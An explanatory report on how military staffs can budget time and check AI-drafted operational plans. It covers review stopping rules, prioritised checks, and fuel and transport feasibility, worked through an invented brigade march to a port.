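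Besides developing only one course of action, a brigade can save time by letting the battalions plan in parallel. It should be slower to cut mission analysis. According to the U.S. Army's *Planning*, Field Manual 5-0 proposes giving 30% of the available time to mission analysis and 20% to developing courses of action, but staffs tend to "jump right to course of action development". A tool that produces an outline on request makes the jump even more tempting. For the brigade, those shares come to 36 and 24 minutes. If the tool does most of the drafting, about 20 minutes become free, and a schedule might look like this:

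| Time | Work | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:10 | Confirm the order, warn the battalions, send out scouts | 10 |
| 12:10–12:45 | Mission analysis | 35 |
| 12:45–12:50 | The tool drafts courses of action and the staff picks one to examine | 5 |
| 12:50–13:20 | Review | 30 |
| 13:20–13:40 | Corrections and the colonel's decision | 20 |
| 13:40–14:00 | Issue the order and answer questions | 20 |

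The number of minutes given to each part is invented, and a real staff would adjust it. The staff could also run the tool at noon, but nobody would yet have worked out which limits to give it.

Software can save time on individual questions too. An essay in War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, recalls six planners in Europe who drew up options for NATO's eastern flank in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They sometimes had only a map and their own knowledge, and a "best guess" estimate took one or two hours, according to the essay. A single estimate could use up the brigade's whole allowance. In a later wargame, a student asked an AI adviser how long a mechanised battalion would need to drive from a port to its objective, and within moments it gave a figure of about six hours. The essay promotes a tool that one of its two authors developed, and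 it describes no check of the six-hour figure. Still, a planner who gets the figure at once can spend ten minutes checking it by hand and finish much sooner than by working it out unaided.

Once the column is moving, the staff has to change an existing order instead of writing a new plan. Army staffs often do this with the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, an extract from a commercial handbook of doctrine, summarises the steps. The staff compares the current situation with the one expected when the order was written, works out what decision the difference calls for, develops a course of action, tests it and implements it. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) lets the division cell that refines the plan from day to day use either this process or the steps of the full planning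 process.

In the rapid process, the staff looks for a timely and effective solution instead of the best one, so it skips the formal comparison of several options. The new course of action must still be feasible (the force has the means), suitable (it achieves the aim within the commander's intent) and acceptable (the result justifies the losses and risk). The staff must also leave the units enough time to carry out the change without disorder. Even the Army's quickest method for a headquarters includes a check on the aim as well as the means, so a machine-made change to the march should pass the same test.

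The Lightning Press explains that leaders reach a quick understanding by combining "their experience and intuition", and much of the analysis may be mental instead of written. Officers who only approved a machine-made plan know it less well than if they had built it, so they may not notice when events depart from it. They may then have to spend some of the time saved at noon studying the plan on the road.

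### Where 72 hours go in air planning

The US system for planning air operations shows more exactly which hours a faster tool could free. Its main product is the air tasking order, which sets the details of every flight in a 24-hour period, including the aircraft, target, refueling tanker and radio frequency. Preparing one takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out the stages, some of which overlap.

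| Stage | Hours before the first flights | Length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | 12 hours | A directive for air operations |
| Choosing targets | 60–36 | 24 hours | A single list of targets in order of priority |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48–18 | 30 hours | A master attack plan |
| Writing and sending the order | 18–12 | 6 hours | The air tasking order, with instructions and airspace rules |

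Headquarters work fills 60 of the 72 hours, which leaves the squadrons 12 hours with the finished order. This is roughly the reverse of the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, which leaves most of the time to subordinates. However, the squadrons do much of the detailed planning of their own missions during the weapons stage.

Planners at headquarters spend many of their hours on clerical work. They have kept the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and classification rules and poor connections often force different commands to work on separate copies, which somebody then has to reconcile. The greater danger is that a planner with an old copy may still have a target that others have since moved to the no-strike list. In the weapons stage, planners contact individual squadrons to find out which aircraft and crews are available. Allocating them to the targets takes another 12 to 18 hours.

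This schedule also makes late changes difficult. Headquarters locks the target list 36 hours before the first flights because adding a target can mean taking an aircraft from another mission, which then needs a different tanker, and so on through the plan. Commanders hold back only a few aircraft for urgent targets. According to a first-hand account in the paper, General Tommy Franks became frustrated during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because he had to wait three or four days to strike a couple of dozen targets that had suddenly become more important.

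Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could allocate the aircraft in minutes, and that the whole step, including human review and revision, might take a few hours. Writing the order would take only as long as people need to review and approve it. These are informed guesses, because the software doesn't yet exist in this form.

If that allocation falls from 15 hours to three, headquarters could lock the target list up to 12 hours later and act on fresher intelligence, or leave the lock where it is and give people 12 more hours to look for mistakes. It could also divide the 12 hours between the two. The paper describes the same choice in its other case, ammunition supply for artillery, where a commander could use the saved time either to react faster or to review plans for longer than is possible today. The software doesn't determine how the saved time is used. If nobody reserves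 some of it for review, commanders who have waited three days for a strike will probably want all of it for speed.

Software cannot shorten every part of the planning process. An older doctrine text, the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, says that developing an order usually takes 44 to 96 hours because of physical constraints, such as distant airfields and the need to have crews ready. Missing data can also delay a fast program. In one example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a program finds two F-35s and two pilots for a target that requires a particular cruise missile. Unless the squadron has shared its training records, someone still has to call to ask whether the pilots are qualified to fire it.

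The people who review an order also have other orders to handle. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024), an air operations centre always has five orders in planning, execution or assessment. If faster drafting leads to more revisions of each order, an experienced reviewer may have less time for each version.

### When to stop reviewing

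Suppose the colonel has tested the deadline and found that delay does have a cost. At some point another minute of reading is worth less than a minute of earlier departure. A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, puts that point where the two are equal. The staff keeps reviewing while

(chance of an undetected fatal flaw) × (chance of finding it in the next minute) × (loss avoided) > (cost of a minute's delay)

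Suppose there is a 30% chance that the plan contains a fatal flaw. (In DASH-2, about 30% of one vendor's recommendations were invalid, though an invalid recommendation is not necessarily fatal.) If there is a flaw, the staff has a 5% chance of finding it in each minute of review. Finding it avoids a loss of 100 units, and each minute of delay causes a loss of 0.5 units. The first minute of review then avoids an expected loss of 0.30 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5 units, three times the loss from the delay.

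Every minute in which the staff finds nothing makes it a little less likely that there is anything to find. After t such minutes, the chance that the plan still has a fatal flaw is

0.3 × 0.95ᵗ ÷ (0.3 × 0.95ᵗ + 0.7)

After ten minutes, the chance of a fatal flaw is 20%, and the next minute of review is worth about 1 unit. After 20 minutes, the chance is 13% and the next minute is worth 0.67. After 27 minutes, the chance is just below 10% and the next minute is worth 0.48. The review should stop there, and the colonel would approve the plan knowing that it still has about a one in ten chance of a fatal flaw.

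How long to review depends heavily on how much harm a delay would do. The rule depends only on how that harm compares with the loss from a failed plan, so the staff don't need to invent units for either. They can ask how long a delay would be as bad as a failed plan.

| Cost of a minute's delay | Delay as bad as a failed plan | Review stops after | Chance of a flaw at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
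| 0.1 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 2% |
| 0.25 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 41 minutes | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 27 minutes | 10% |
| 1 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 11 minutes | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1 hour 7 minutes | No review | 30% |

An officer who skips a review for lack of time is in effect claiming that the delay would do as much harm as those in the bottom rows of the table, and few delays do. That claim may be true when missiles are in the air, but it is much harder to believe when a column will spend hours on the road.

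The other inputs are difficult to know. If each minute of delay loses 0.5, a tool with a 3% failure rate, like the best one in DASH-3, would need no review, since the first minute would gain only 0.15. At 10%, the first minute would gain as much as the delay loses. A commander who trusts an error rate from a vendor or a tidy experiment could therefore use this arithmetic to justify approving plans unread. The error rate has to come from conditions like the ones the brigade faces, and for most tools nobody has published such a rate.

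The Air Force's experiments evaluated plans and did not measure how fast reviewers find flaws, so they provide no evidence about the rate of 5% a minute. A lower rate does not always justify a much longer review. If the staff found flaws at 10% a minute, it should stop after 20 minutes, when the chance that one remains would be 5%. At 2.5% a minute, it should stop after 22 minutes, even though that chance would still be 20%, because more reading would achieve so little. Time pressure may also change how much reviewers rely on the tool's advice, which would alter the rate during the review.

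The staff won't find some flaws however long it reads, such as a bridge limit that appears in none of its documents. If a third of the possible fatal flaws are of this kind, the review should stop after 16 minutes, with a 21% chance that a flaw is still in the plan. The colonel would do better to use the remaining time to phone someone who knows the bridge.

Looking only one minute ahead can also mislead. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to get an answer from the bridge's engineers, and the answer has a 40% chance of exposing a fatal flaw if there is one. The first 14 minutes reveal nothing, so a staff that applied the rule strictly would never make the call. But the whole call is worth 0.30 × 0.40 × 100 = 12 units and the wait loses only 7.5, so the staff should call early and read the plan while waiting.

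The harm from delay is the one input that the colonel can change directly. If the battalions are told at noon that they will march to the port, they can refuel and load while headquarters reviews the plan, and a late order harms them less. Giving that warning would take ten minutes of work. If it halved the harm from delay from 0.5 to 0.25 a minute, the worthwhile review would grow by 14 minutes, from 27 to 41.

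## What to check in the plan, and in what order

An officer deciding whether to approve a plan should start with whatever could make the whole plan worthless. Orders begin with the situation, including the enemy, because the units that carry them out need to know it first. An officer who reads from the top may therefore run out of time before reaching the paragraph on fuel. Military doctrine contains most of the right questions but doesn't rank them.

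### The tests in doctrine

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (June 2026) sets five tests for a course of action. The staff should adjust or reject any option that fails one of them before the commander sees it. US joint doctrine has nearly the same five tests, but calls a suitable plan "adequate" and an exclusive one "distinguishable".

The examples in the table are alternative plans for the brigade's march to the port. Each plan passes the test in its own row but fails a test in another row.

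| Test | Question | A plan that passes it but fails another |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Does it accomplish the mission and follow the commander's guidance? | The whole brigade reaches the port in time, using twice the fuel it has (not feasible) |
| Feasibility | Is it possible with the likely time, space and resources, and in these surroundings? | The brigade makes an easy march to a town 80 km short of the port (not suitable) |
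| Acceptability | Are the likely results worth the casualties, damage and other costs? | A low-risk march, with no word on who does what at the port (not complete) |
| Completeness and compliance | Does it cover who, what, when, where, why and roughly how, and follow doctrine? | A fully detailed attack through a crowded town, when an empty road leads round it (not acceptable) |
| Exclusivity | Does it differ enough from the other options to show its own strengths and weaknesses? | An airlift, which nobody else has proposed because there are no aircraft (not feasible) |

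NATO calls all five "viability" tests, so the term covers a plan's aim as well as its means. A plan that has the means passes only the feasibility test.

The tests have gaps that matter when time is short. If the commander has asked for only one course of action to save time, the exclusivity test can't be applied because there is nothing to compare it with. None of the five tests addresses the law, which the doctrine covers elsewhere, or the age of the information behind the plan. The tests are also easy to pass on paper, because a language model can write a confident paragraph under each heading even if the plan is bad.

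### An order for the checks

A sensible order is to check the plan's purpose first, then the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, irreversible acts, legality and rules of engagement, the source and age of the data, and finally coordination details.

The order matters because reviews get cut short. To use invented numbers, suppose a check on purpose takes three minutes and exposes a serious flaw in 5% of plans, while a check on coordination takes 30 minutes and exposes a serious flaw in 10%, turning up flaws at a steady rate. If the colonel demands an answer after ten minutes, a staff that began with purpose will have found about seven flaws per hundred plans, compared with about three for a staff that began with coordination. Another reason to start with purpose is that the battalions may notice a timing error later, but they are much less likely to notice that the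 brigade is pursuing the wrong aim.

**Purpose.** The reviewer compares the plan with the order from higher command and asks what the brigade would have achieved if everything went perfectly. The reviewer should use the original order because the tool's summary of the mission may already contain a mistake. The reviewer should also ask which aims have priority if the brigade can't achieve them all. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, warns that language models tend to produce plans that weight objectives evenly, which look complete but don't settle which objective matters most. Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where the staff used such models in live campaign planning. If the brigade's plan gives equal priority to guarding the port and protecting civilians on the road to it, the colonel still has to choose between them.

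**Fatal assumptions.** The staff lists the plan's assumptions and identifies which ones would make it fail, rather than just go less well, if they were false. Only these fatal assumptions need attention at this stage. For each, someone writes down who could confirm it, by when, and what the first sign of trouble would be. If nobody can confirm an assumption in time, the commander has to knowingly accept the risk or choose a plan that doesn't depend on that assumption.

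**Irreversible acts** include firing on a target, blowing up a bridge, crossing a border and committing the last reserve. For each one, the reviewer finds the last moment when the brigade could still stop it, and asks whether the act could happen later in the plan without doing harm. A mistake in a reversible step wastes time and fuel, but the brigade can usually recover from it.

**Legality and rules of engagement.** Rules of engagement are the limits that higher authority sets on when and how soldiers may use force. This check comes fourth because a lawyer can answer much sooner from a short list of what the plan would destroy, seize or cross than from the whole document. An unlawful act still rules out a plan whenever someone discovers it.

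**Source and age of the data.** A plan may contain hundreds of facts, too many to trace in two hours. By this point the staff knows which facts support the irreversible actions and the assumptions that would make the plan fail if wrong, and can trace those facts to the original reports. It should ask when each report was written, what has probably changed since, and whether two reports that agree came from the same source.

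**Coordination details** (unit names, timings, boundaries and radio frequencies) come last. Errors in them can kill people, but correcting those errors rarely changes the choice of plan, and both software and the battalions can help find them. The colonel can approve the plan before this check is finished, but the brigade shouldn't move until it is.

The staff should send any questions for another government first, even if other checks are more fundamental, because an answer may take hours. It can do those checks while it waits.

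### What to leave to software

Ordinary software could catch most of the errors that one brigade staff found in machine-written orders. Three captains from the 101st Airborne Division describe the errors in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Their brigade used AI tools throughout an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The section chiefs found wrong unit names, phase lines (lines on the map that mark stages of an advance) in reverse order, and plausible names for control measures that weren't in the division's order. Some travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The text was polished, and the tools had flagged none of these mistakes.

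A program can compare every unit name with the official list, confirm that the phase lines run in the right direction and recalculate the travel times from a road database. It can also compare vehicle weights with bridge limits, look for targets on the no-strike list and mark every report more than a day old. People do these checks slowly and badly, especially when they're tired. But the program needs a source of data separate from the one used to write the plan. A language model that checks its own order against the same documents may well miss a unit name it invented.

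Software can't settle whether an old report still matters, because that depends on what the enemy has done since. Nor can it decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Some items fall between these judgments and the clerical checks, because people express them as numbers that leave a lot out. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses the American body count in Vietnam as a warning. The Pentagon treated enemy dead as a measure of progress. A program could have added up the reports perfectly, but units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and a later survey found that only 2% of American commanders considered the measure effective.

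Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, accepts that force ratios and rates of advance are useful in planning but objects to relying on them alone. Morale, leadership and surprise also decide battles, and nobody has found a dependable way to calculate them. For the march to the port, a program can confirm that each vehicle has two drivers, but the battalion's officers will know whether those drivers have slept.

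Officers may also rely most on a planning tool where they are least able to check it. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which some students had access to a language model. They used it more often for work outside their own specialty. An artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. It is natural to use a source of basic knowledge this way, but the officer who asked for the supply figures may be the wrong person to approve them.

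### Ten minutes, two hours and two days

These times run from when the headquarters has to start work to when its answer goes out. In the ten-minute version, the staff receives a finished plan. The two longer versions include some drafting, so only part of the time goes to reading.

| Check | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare the plan's mission sentence with the order from above (2 minutes) | Write down the purpose before the tool drafts anything, and agree which aim comes first | Confirm the purpose with the higher commander and compare plans built on different priorities |
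| Fatal assumptions | Name the worst one or two and phone someone about one (3 minutes) | List about five, send out questions early and look for an option that survives each failure | Confirm each from a separate source and war-game the plan against the enemy's likeliest and most dangerous actions |
| Irreversible acts | Find the first one and ask whether it can wait (2 minutes) | Set a last stopping time for each | Rearrange the plan so that they come as late as possible |
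| Law and rules of engagement | Ask whether any step needs permission that the force lacks (2 minutes) | Have a lawyer read the list of irreversible acts | Complete a full legal review and request missing permissions |
| Data | Check the date of the most important report (1 minute) | Trace the figures behind the fatal assumptions | Send out new reconnaissance and check the dates again at the end |
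| Coordination | Nothing | Run automatic checks and try a few items by hand | Go through the order line by line and rehearse it with the units |
| What remains unchecked | Most assumptions, all alternatives, the enemy's response and every timing | Most enemy responses, and anything that nobody within reach of a phone knows | What the enemy and allies intend, and whatever changes after the last check |

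After ten minutes, so much of the plan remains unchecked that the commander should normally approve only steps the force can still reverse. If the commander must also approve irreversible steps, they should know that nobody has checked the timings.

With two days, the staff can run a war game, which can show where the plan is weak, but NATO says the result doesn't validate or invalidate a course of action. The staff also has to keep some time to recheck the important facts, because a report that was fresh on Monday morning is two days old when the commander approves the plan on Wednesday.

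The Modern War Institute article reports that in the Fort Polk exercise, the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order, and completed three full orders in about 23 hours each. The captains consider this much faster than most brigades manage. A staff with two hours should therefore expect to check an outline, the routes and the main timings. It probably can't produce and check a complete order with annexes, however fast its software is.

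Their staff also worked out the courses of action, the central step, without AI. The plans officer did this at a map with the commander and the operations officer, then talked through the chosen concept for 20 minutes while software transcribed it. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The officers therefore knew the concept before they read the draft. A staff that lets software propose the concept should first write down something of its own to compare it with.

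### The brigade's two hours

At 12:10, before anyone opens the planning tool, the brigade's staff writes one sentence stating that the purpose is to protect the civilians at the port until the last ship has left. A war game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 shows why this should come first. According to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, a team asked its AI system for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. Half an hour into play, when the players had realised that the plan was flawed, one of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly lost them the game. The evidence comes from one team on one day, and Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal, but writing down the purpose first takes only a few minutes and could help prevent the same mistake.

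The staff then lists what must be true for the plan to work. The port must still be in friendly hands, the roads must be usable, and the ships must arrive tomorrow morning. The division's order says that the evacuation is "expected" to begin then, so an officer phones to ask how firm the timing is and learns that the ships could come three hours early or a day late.

At 12:50 the tool has three courses of action ready. In one, the brigade travels in a single column. In another, it moves in three groups with long halts between them, and in the last, one battalion hurries ahead and the rest follow. Each has its own name, map, timetable and list of advantages.

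For each assumption on its list, the staff asks which options would still work if it were false. All three options follow the coast road, which crosses a river bridge in a corner of a neighbouring state. The tool's road data shows the bridge as open and strong enough for tanks. But the brigade needs the neighbour's consent to use it, and nobody in the brigade knows whether its own government has asked. If the neighbour refuses, all three options fail. They differ only in their timetables, so they do not pass NATO's exclusivity test.

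An officer phones division again at 12:55. The colonel can't authorise a border crossing, and only the government can ask for consent. Division expects an answer some time in the evening. Meanwhile the staff tells the tool to find a route that stays on this side of the border, and it proposes an inland road 60 km longer, which adds two hours at 30 km/h. Division had allowed three hours for breakdowns, so the staff can compare the two roads.

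| When the ships arrive | Coast road, if the neighbour consents | Inland road |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours early | No time in hand | Two hours late |
| As ordered | Three hours in hand | One hour in hand |
| A day late | 27 hours in hand | 25 hours in hand |

The coast road is better in every row if the other government consents to its use, and useless otherwise, whatever the ships do. The inland road needs no consent, but it leaves a column of 900 vehicles only one hour for breakdowns, and it fails if the ships come early. The colonel has to decide whether depending on another government is worse than having a thin margin, a choice that none of the three original options showed.

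Both roads share their first 90 km, so the colonel approves departure at 18:00 with the inland road as the default. The leading vehicles will reach the junction at about 21:00 and will turn towards the coast only if division has passed on the neighbour's consent by then. This gives the diplomats three more hours without delaying the column, and if their message is late, the brigade will not enter another country without consent. The colonel also tells the operations officer to check the evacuation date again just before 18:00. If the ships have been delayed by a day, the brigade can stay where it is and let the drivers sleep.

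By 13:20 the staff have a better plan than the tool first offered, and a fairly clear idea of what they haven't checked. Nobody has studied how an enemy might react on the inland road or calculated the fuel needed for another 60 km.

### Asking the tool for a different plan

The staff found the inland road by changing one condition and asking again. Denzel describes planners at US Forces Japan who did something similar on a larger scale when they asked language models to describe the command's roles in a single scheme. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy and diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. The models produced several tidy, easily defended schemes, but each failed at a different point, usually because it made one role subordinate to another.

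The planners compared where each scheme failed and concluded that no single scheme would fit. Rather than choose the least bad one, they recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and priorities. Denzel argues that staffs should routinely present commanders with several consistent versions and show where each fails. His article is a participant's account and contains no measurements, but the method is easy to try because a new version takes so little time to produce.

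To get a plan with a different framing, the brigade has to change the plan's goal, since asking for "another option" may bring back the same march with new halts. It could tell the tool to plan as if the civilians' safety mattered more than getting the whole brigade there. The tool might then suggest sending a small force ahead by helicopter. The brigade could also ask for a plan in which no soldier crosses the border, or one in which the ships arrive before the brigade.

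The staff can also ask for five conditions, any one of which would make the plan fail, with the earliest time the brigade would notice each one and the passage in the documents that supports each answer. This is more useful than asking "What are the risks?", which tends to produce a list of general worries about weather and enemy action. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting for people to answer.

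Such lists will usually have gaps. In an exercise for Army strategists on 1 July 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf also describe, students used an AI system to help work out a response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor the system brought it up. An instructor noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that this kind of AI can't reason about things without precedent. One exercise with a model that has since been replaced is weak evidence for that, particularly since the students missed Taiwan too. Still, Scale AI's tests in 2026 also found that models often leave out what no document states. Someone on the staff should therefore spend a few minutes considering what the documents don't mention before reading the tool's list.

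The tool's own explanation of its plan is weak evidence that the plan is sound. Its explanation for using the coast road might be that the road is the shortest and the bridge can carry tanks. Both statements are true, but the plan still leaves out the border. A language model generates the explanation from the same documents as the plan, so the explanation often has the same omissions. It also might not describe the calculation that produced the plan. It is most useful as a list of claims to check, such as the strength of the bridge.

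Changing an input and rerunning the tool gives better evidence of whether the tool used that input than its explanation does. The staff can move the evacuation by a day, or mark the bridge as closed. If the ships come a day later and the plan still has the brigade rushing to leave at 18:00, the tool probably wasn't using the date. The test takes about a minute, and the staff can repeat it for every fatal assumption on their list.

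### Whether the list becomes a ritual

People who fill in the same list every day learn to do it without thinking. Denzel has seen something similar with AI, where staffs dutifully repeat that judgment cannot be automated and then treat a coherent machine-made recommendation as if it were a decision. Repeating the principle changes nothing and may even make them feel entitled to carry on. A list of six checks could easily have the same effect, and a signed form would then make an unread plan look reviewed.

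Another reason Wilcox and Metcalf reject step-by-step checklists is that the technology changes too fast. They prefer general principles, such as thinking about a problem before consulting the machine. Their objection is strong against instructions for a particular tool, which may be out of date within months, but weaker against questions about purpose, assumptions and irreversible acts, which would be the same if a person had written the plan.

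Other writers want more structure. Chapa and Cantu recommend prepared prompts and fixed points in the planning process at which a team must use AI to test its assumptions. They found that students otherwise used the tool mostly in mission analysis and much less in later steps, often replacing it with small-group discussion. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, proposes mandatory pauses for reflection in training exercises to strengthen independent judgment. Such pauses can become a formality. None of these writers measured how many errors a list or a pause catches, so the case for either rests on experience and argument.

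The wording of the list probably makes the most difference. Anyone can answer "Assumptions checked: yes/no" in a second without knowing the plan, but it is much harder to answer "Which assumption, if false, would make this plan fail, who confirmed it, and at what time?" without reading it. The entry on the brigade's form might be that the coast road depends on the neighbour's consent, that division had no answer at 12:55, and that the column will take the inland road unless one arrives by 21:00. A colonel can see at once whether such an entry makes sense, and an investigator can check it afterwards. Denzel similarly wants staffs to change their behaviour in ways that others can audit.

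A headquarters can also check its own approval record. If one plan in ten has a serious flaw and reviewers catch every one, there is still about a 12% chance that they will find none in 20 consecutive plans. If three in ten are flawed, the chance is less than one in a thousand. A staff that has approved 20 machine-made plans without changing any may have an excellent tool, but it should first check that its reviewers have been reading the plans.

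## Testing the plan against supply and transport

At 13:20 the brigade's staff had just made the inland road the default route to the port. This added 60 km to the march, and nobody had worked out how much fuel that would take. A logistics officer can do that in a few minutes with simple arithmetic, but the colonel cannot calculate how the enemy will react or how much damage to a town the government would accept. Supply and transport are therefore usually the fastest part of a plan to check.

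Checking a plan against supply and transport is more useful for rejecting it than for confirming it, because even if a brigade has enough fuel, the plan may still send it to the wrong town.

Finding a shortage helps only if somebody changes the plan because of it. In a process called logistics feedback, the planners tell the logistics officers what the force needs, where and by when, and the logistics officers reply with what they can deliver and when. The planners then adjust the plan, and both sides run the figures again because a different plan has different needs. If the staff writes the supply paragraph after the colonel has chosen a plan, the paragraph only records the consequences of that choice.

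### The fuel for the march

All the brigade's figures are invented. Its 900 vehicles drive 400 km on the coast road and burn an average of 1.5 litres per kilometre:

900 × 400 × 1.5 = 540,000 litres

The brigade has 40 tankers that hold 9,500 litres each. If 90% of them work and each makes two trips a day, they deliver

40 × 9,500 × 0.9 × 2 = 684,000 litres a day

In the good case, the tankers can deliver the fuel in one day with 144,000 litres to spare. In the bad case, only 60% of the tankers work and each makes one trip a day, so they deliver 228,000 litres a day and need about 2.4 days. If the brigade takes the inland road, it burns 621,000 litres, which reduces the spare fuel to 63,000 litres in the good case and extends delivery to 2.7 days in the bad case.

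These inputs are plausible for a brigade with many tanks. A common US Army fuel truck holds 2,500 gallons, or about 9,500 litres. A heavy tank burns four or five litres per kilometre on a road, and most army trucks burn around one or less. A brigade with 100 tanks burning 5 litres per kilometre, 250 lighter armoured vehicles burning 1.6 and 550 trucks burning 0.8 averages about 1.5 litres per kilometre per vehicle. That figure is too high for a brigade without tanks.

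The sum leaves out the fuel already in the vehicles. Most of them can drive about 400 km on a full tank, so the brigade could reach the port by the coast road even if the tankers were late. It would arrive with almost no fuel, and in the bad case it would take more than two days before every vehicle could move again. On the inland road, many of the heavy tanks would run out of fuel before reaching the port unless a tanker met them on the way.

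The reviewer can find the weakest input by checking how much each one could worsen, with the others unchanged, before one day is no longer enough.

| Input | Value in the plan | Limit on the coast road | Limit on the inland road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers in working order | 90% | 71% | 82% |
| Trips per tanker per day | 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Litres burned per kilometre | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.65 |

The reviewer should start with the trips. Losing the second trip halves the deliveries, while a fall in working tankers from 90% to 60% cuts them by a third. The number of trips also depends on something the sum doesn't mention, which is the distance between the depot and the vehicles:

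trips per day = 24 ÷ (2 × distance ÷ speed + hours to load and unload)

At 30 km/h, with three hours per trip for loading and unloading, a tanker can make two round trips a day only if the depot is within 135 km of where the vehicles refuel. For one trip, the limit is 315 km. The port is 400 km from the brigade's starting point, so tankers that fill up there would manage about 0.8 trips a day, and only with relief drivers.

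The most useful question is therefore where the tankers fill up. A working fuel depot at the port would largely solve the problem, because the tankers would drive only a few kilometres to it, but if the nearest depot is 250 km away, they cannot make two trips a day. Someone can then count the working tankers in the yard and check the consumption rate against records of the brigade's last long march.

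### Changing the plan before and after approval

Suppose the nearest depot turns out to be 250 km from the port, and only 24 of the 40 tankers work. The logistics officer helps more by telling the colonel that the brigade can have 228,000 litres a day at the port than by calling the plan impossible, because the planners can work with that number. Calling the plan impossible ends the discussion and may also be wrong, as the German argument over railway timetables in 1914 suggests.

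A tank burns about 2,300 litres on the inland road, as much as six trucks. Leaving the 100 tanks behind would save 230,000 litres, roughly a day's deliveries. The brigade would then need about 391,000 litres, which would take 1.7 days to deliver. To cut that to one day, it would have to borrow 18 more working fuel tankers from division. The colonel can keep the tanks and have a brigade that can barely move for almost three days, or leave them behind and have a lighter brigade ready sooner. The logistics officer can calculate the fuel and time for both options, but the choice depends on what the brigade may have to do at the port.

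The staff can get through two or three rounds of this in the 20 minutes set aside for corrections before 13:40. An average of 1.5 litres is accurate enough for choosing between plans, and separate figures for each type of vehicle can wait until the battalions load.

Once the column is moving, the staff can measure fuel use instead of estimating it. The first 90 km, up to the junction where the routes divide, should take about 135 litres per vehicle. If the leading battalion has burned an average of 180, it is using two litres per kilometre, and the rest of the march will need a third more fuel than planned. The colonel should therefore make the junction a decision point for fuel as well, and decide before departure what to do in that case. For example, the rear battalion could stop there until tankers reach it.

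### Deployment lists and the transport test

To move several divisions across an ocean, the planners work from a database called time-phased force and deployment data, or the deployment list for short. Sõnaveeb's online dictionary entry *time-phased force and deployment data, time-phased force deployment data* reproduces the military definition. The list covers the units already in place and the units that must move, with their routes and the order in which they should reach the port of arrival. It also includes the people and cargo that travel separately, and an estimate of the shared ships and aircraft the move will require.

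Planners test the list by simulating the move day by day. The software assigns loads to available ships and aircraft in order of priority, sends them through ports of limited size and records when each load arrives. Any load that arrives after the date the commander needs it is a shortfall.

In an invented example, a commander needs 30,000 tonnes of equipment ashore by day 10. From day 5, ships can bring in 5,000 tonnes a day, so the last load would arrive exactly on time. But the port can unload only 3,000 tonnes a day. By day 10, only 18,000 tonnes would be ashore, and unloading the rest would take until day 14. More ships would only make the queue longer. The planners can use a second port, send a smaller force, put the most urgent equipment on the first ships or start the operation four days later.

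For large US plans, Transportation Command judges whether the move is "grossly" feasible, meaning that the available transport could move roughly the right amount in roughly the right time. *Did You Know?*, a page from Argonne, the US national laboratory that builds one of the command's tools, gives a fuller list of what the command needs to know, including the capacity of ports and other infrastructure and any shortages of aircraft, ships, trucks or trains. A list of shortfalls is more useful to planners than a pass or a fail because it shows them what to change.

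A plan can also pass because the software leaves something out. *Integrating the Joint Operations Feasibility Tool with JFAST* describes JFAST, a program that tests transport all the way from a unit's home to the theatre of war. Yet an undated project summary, USTRANSCOM's *Total Transportation Feasibility Model*, calls the ability to model strategic air refuelling an "essential, and overdue" addition to JFAST. Transport aircraft compete with bombers and fighters for the same refuelling aircraft. If a model ignores that competition, a plan could pass even though it needs more refuelling aircraft than exist.

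The list also links units, so changing one line can disrupt many others. This caused a quarrel between civilian and military leaders before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### DART in the Gulf deployment

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the United States had no plan ready for sending an army to Saudi Arabia. *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993), a study for the research institute RAND, describes how planners improvised while colleagues were already sending off the first units. In six months the Army selected nearly 300,000 troops and more than a million tons of equipment and supplies for the move. The planners' computers were overloaded and hard to use, the databases lacked safeguards, and entries about movements were difficult to correct.

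The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) came out of a research programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. BBN, one of the companies that built it, reported in *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) that the developers demonstrated DART on 25 July and again on 3 August, the day after the invasion. They installed it at Transportation Command in mid-August and spent the autumn adapting it to the crisis. The command then used it for parts of the deployment.

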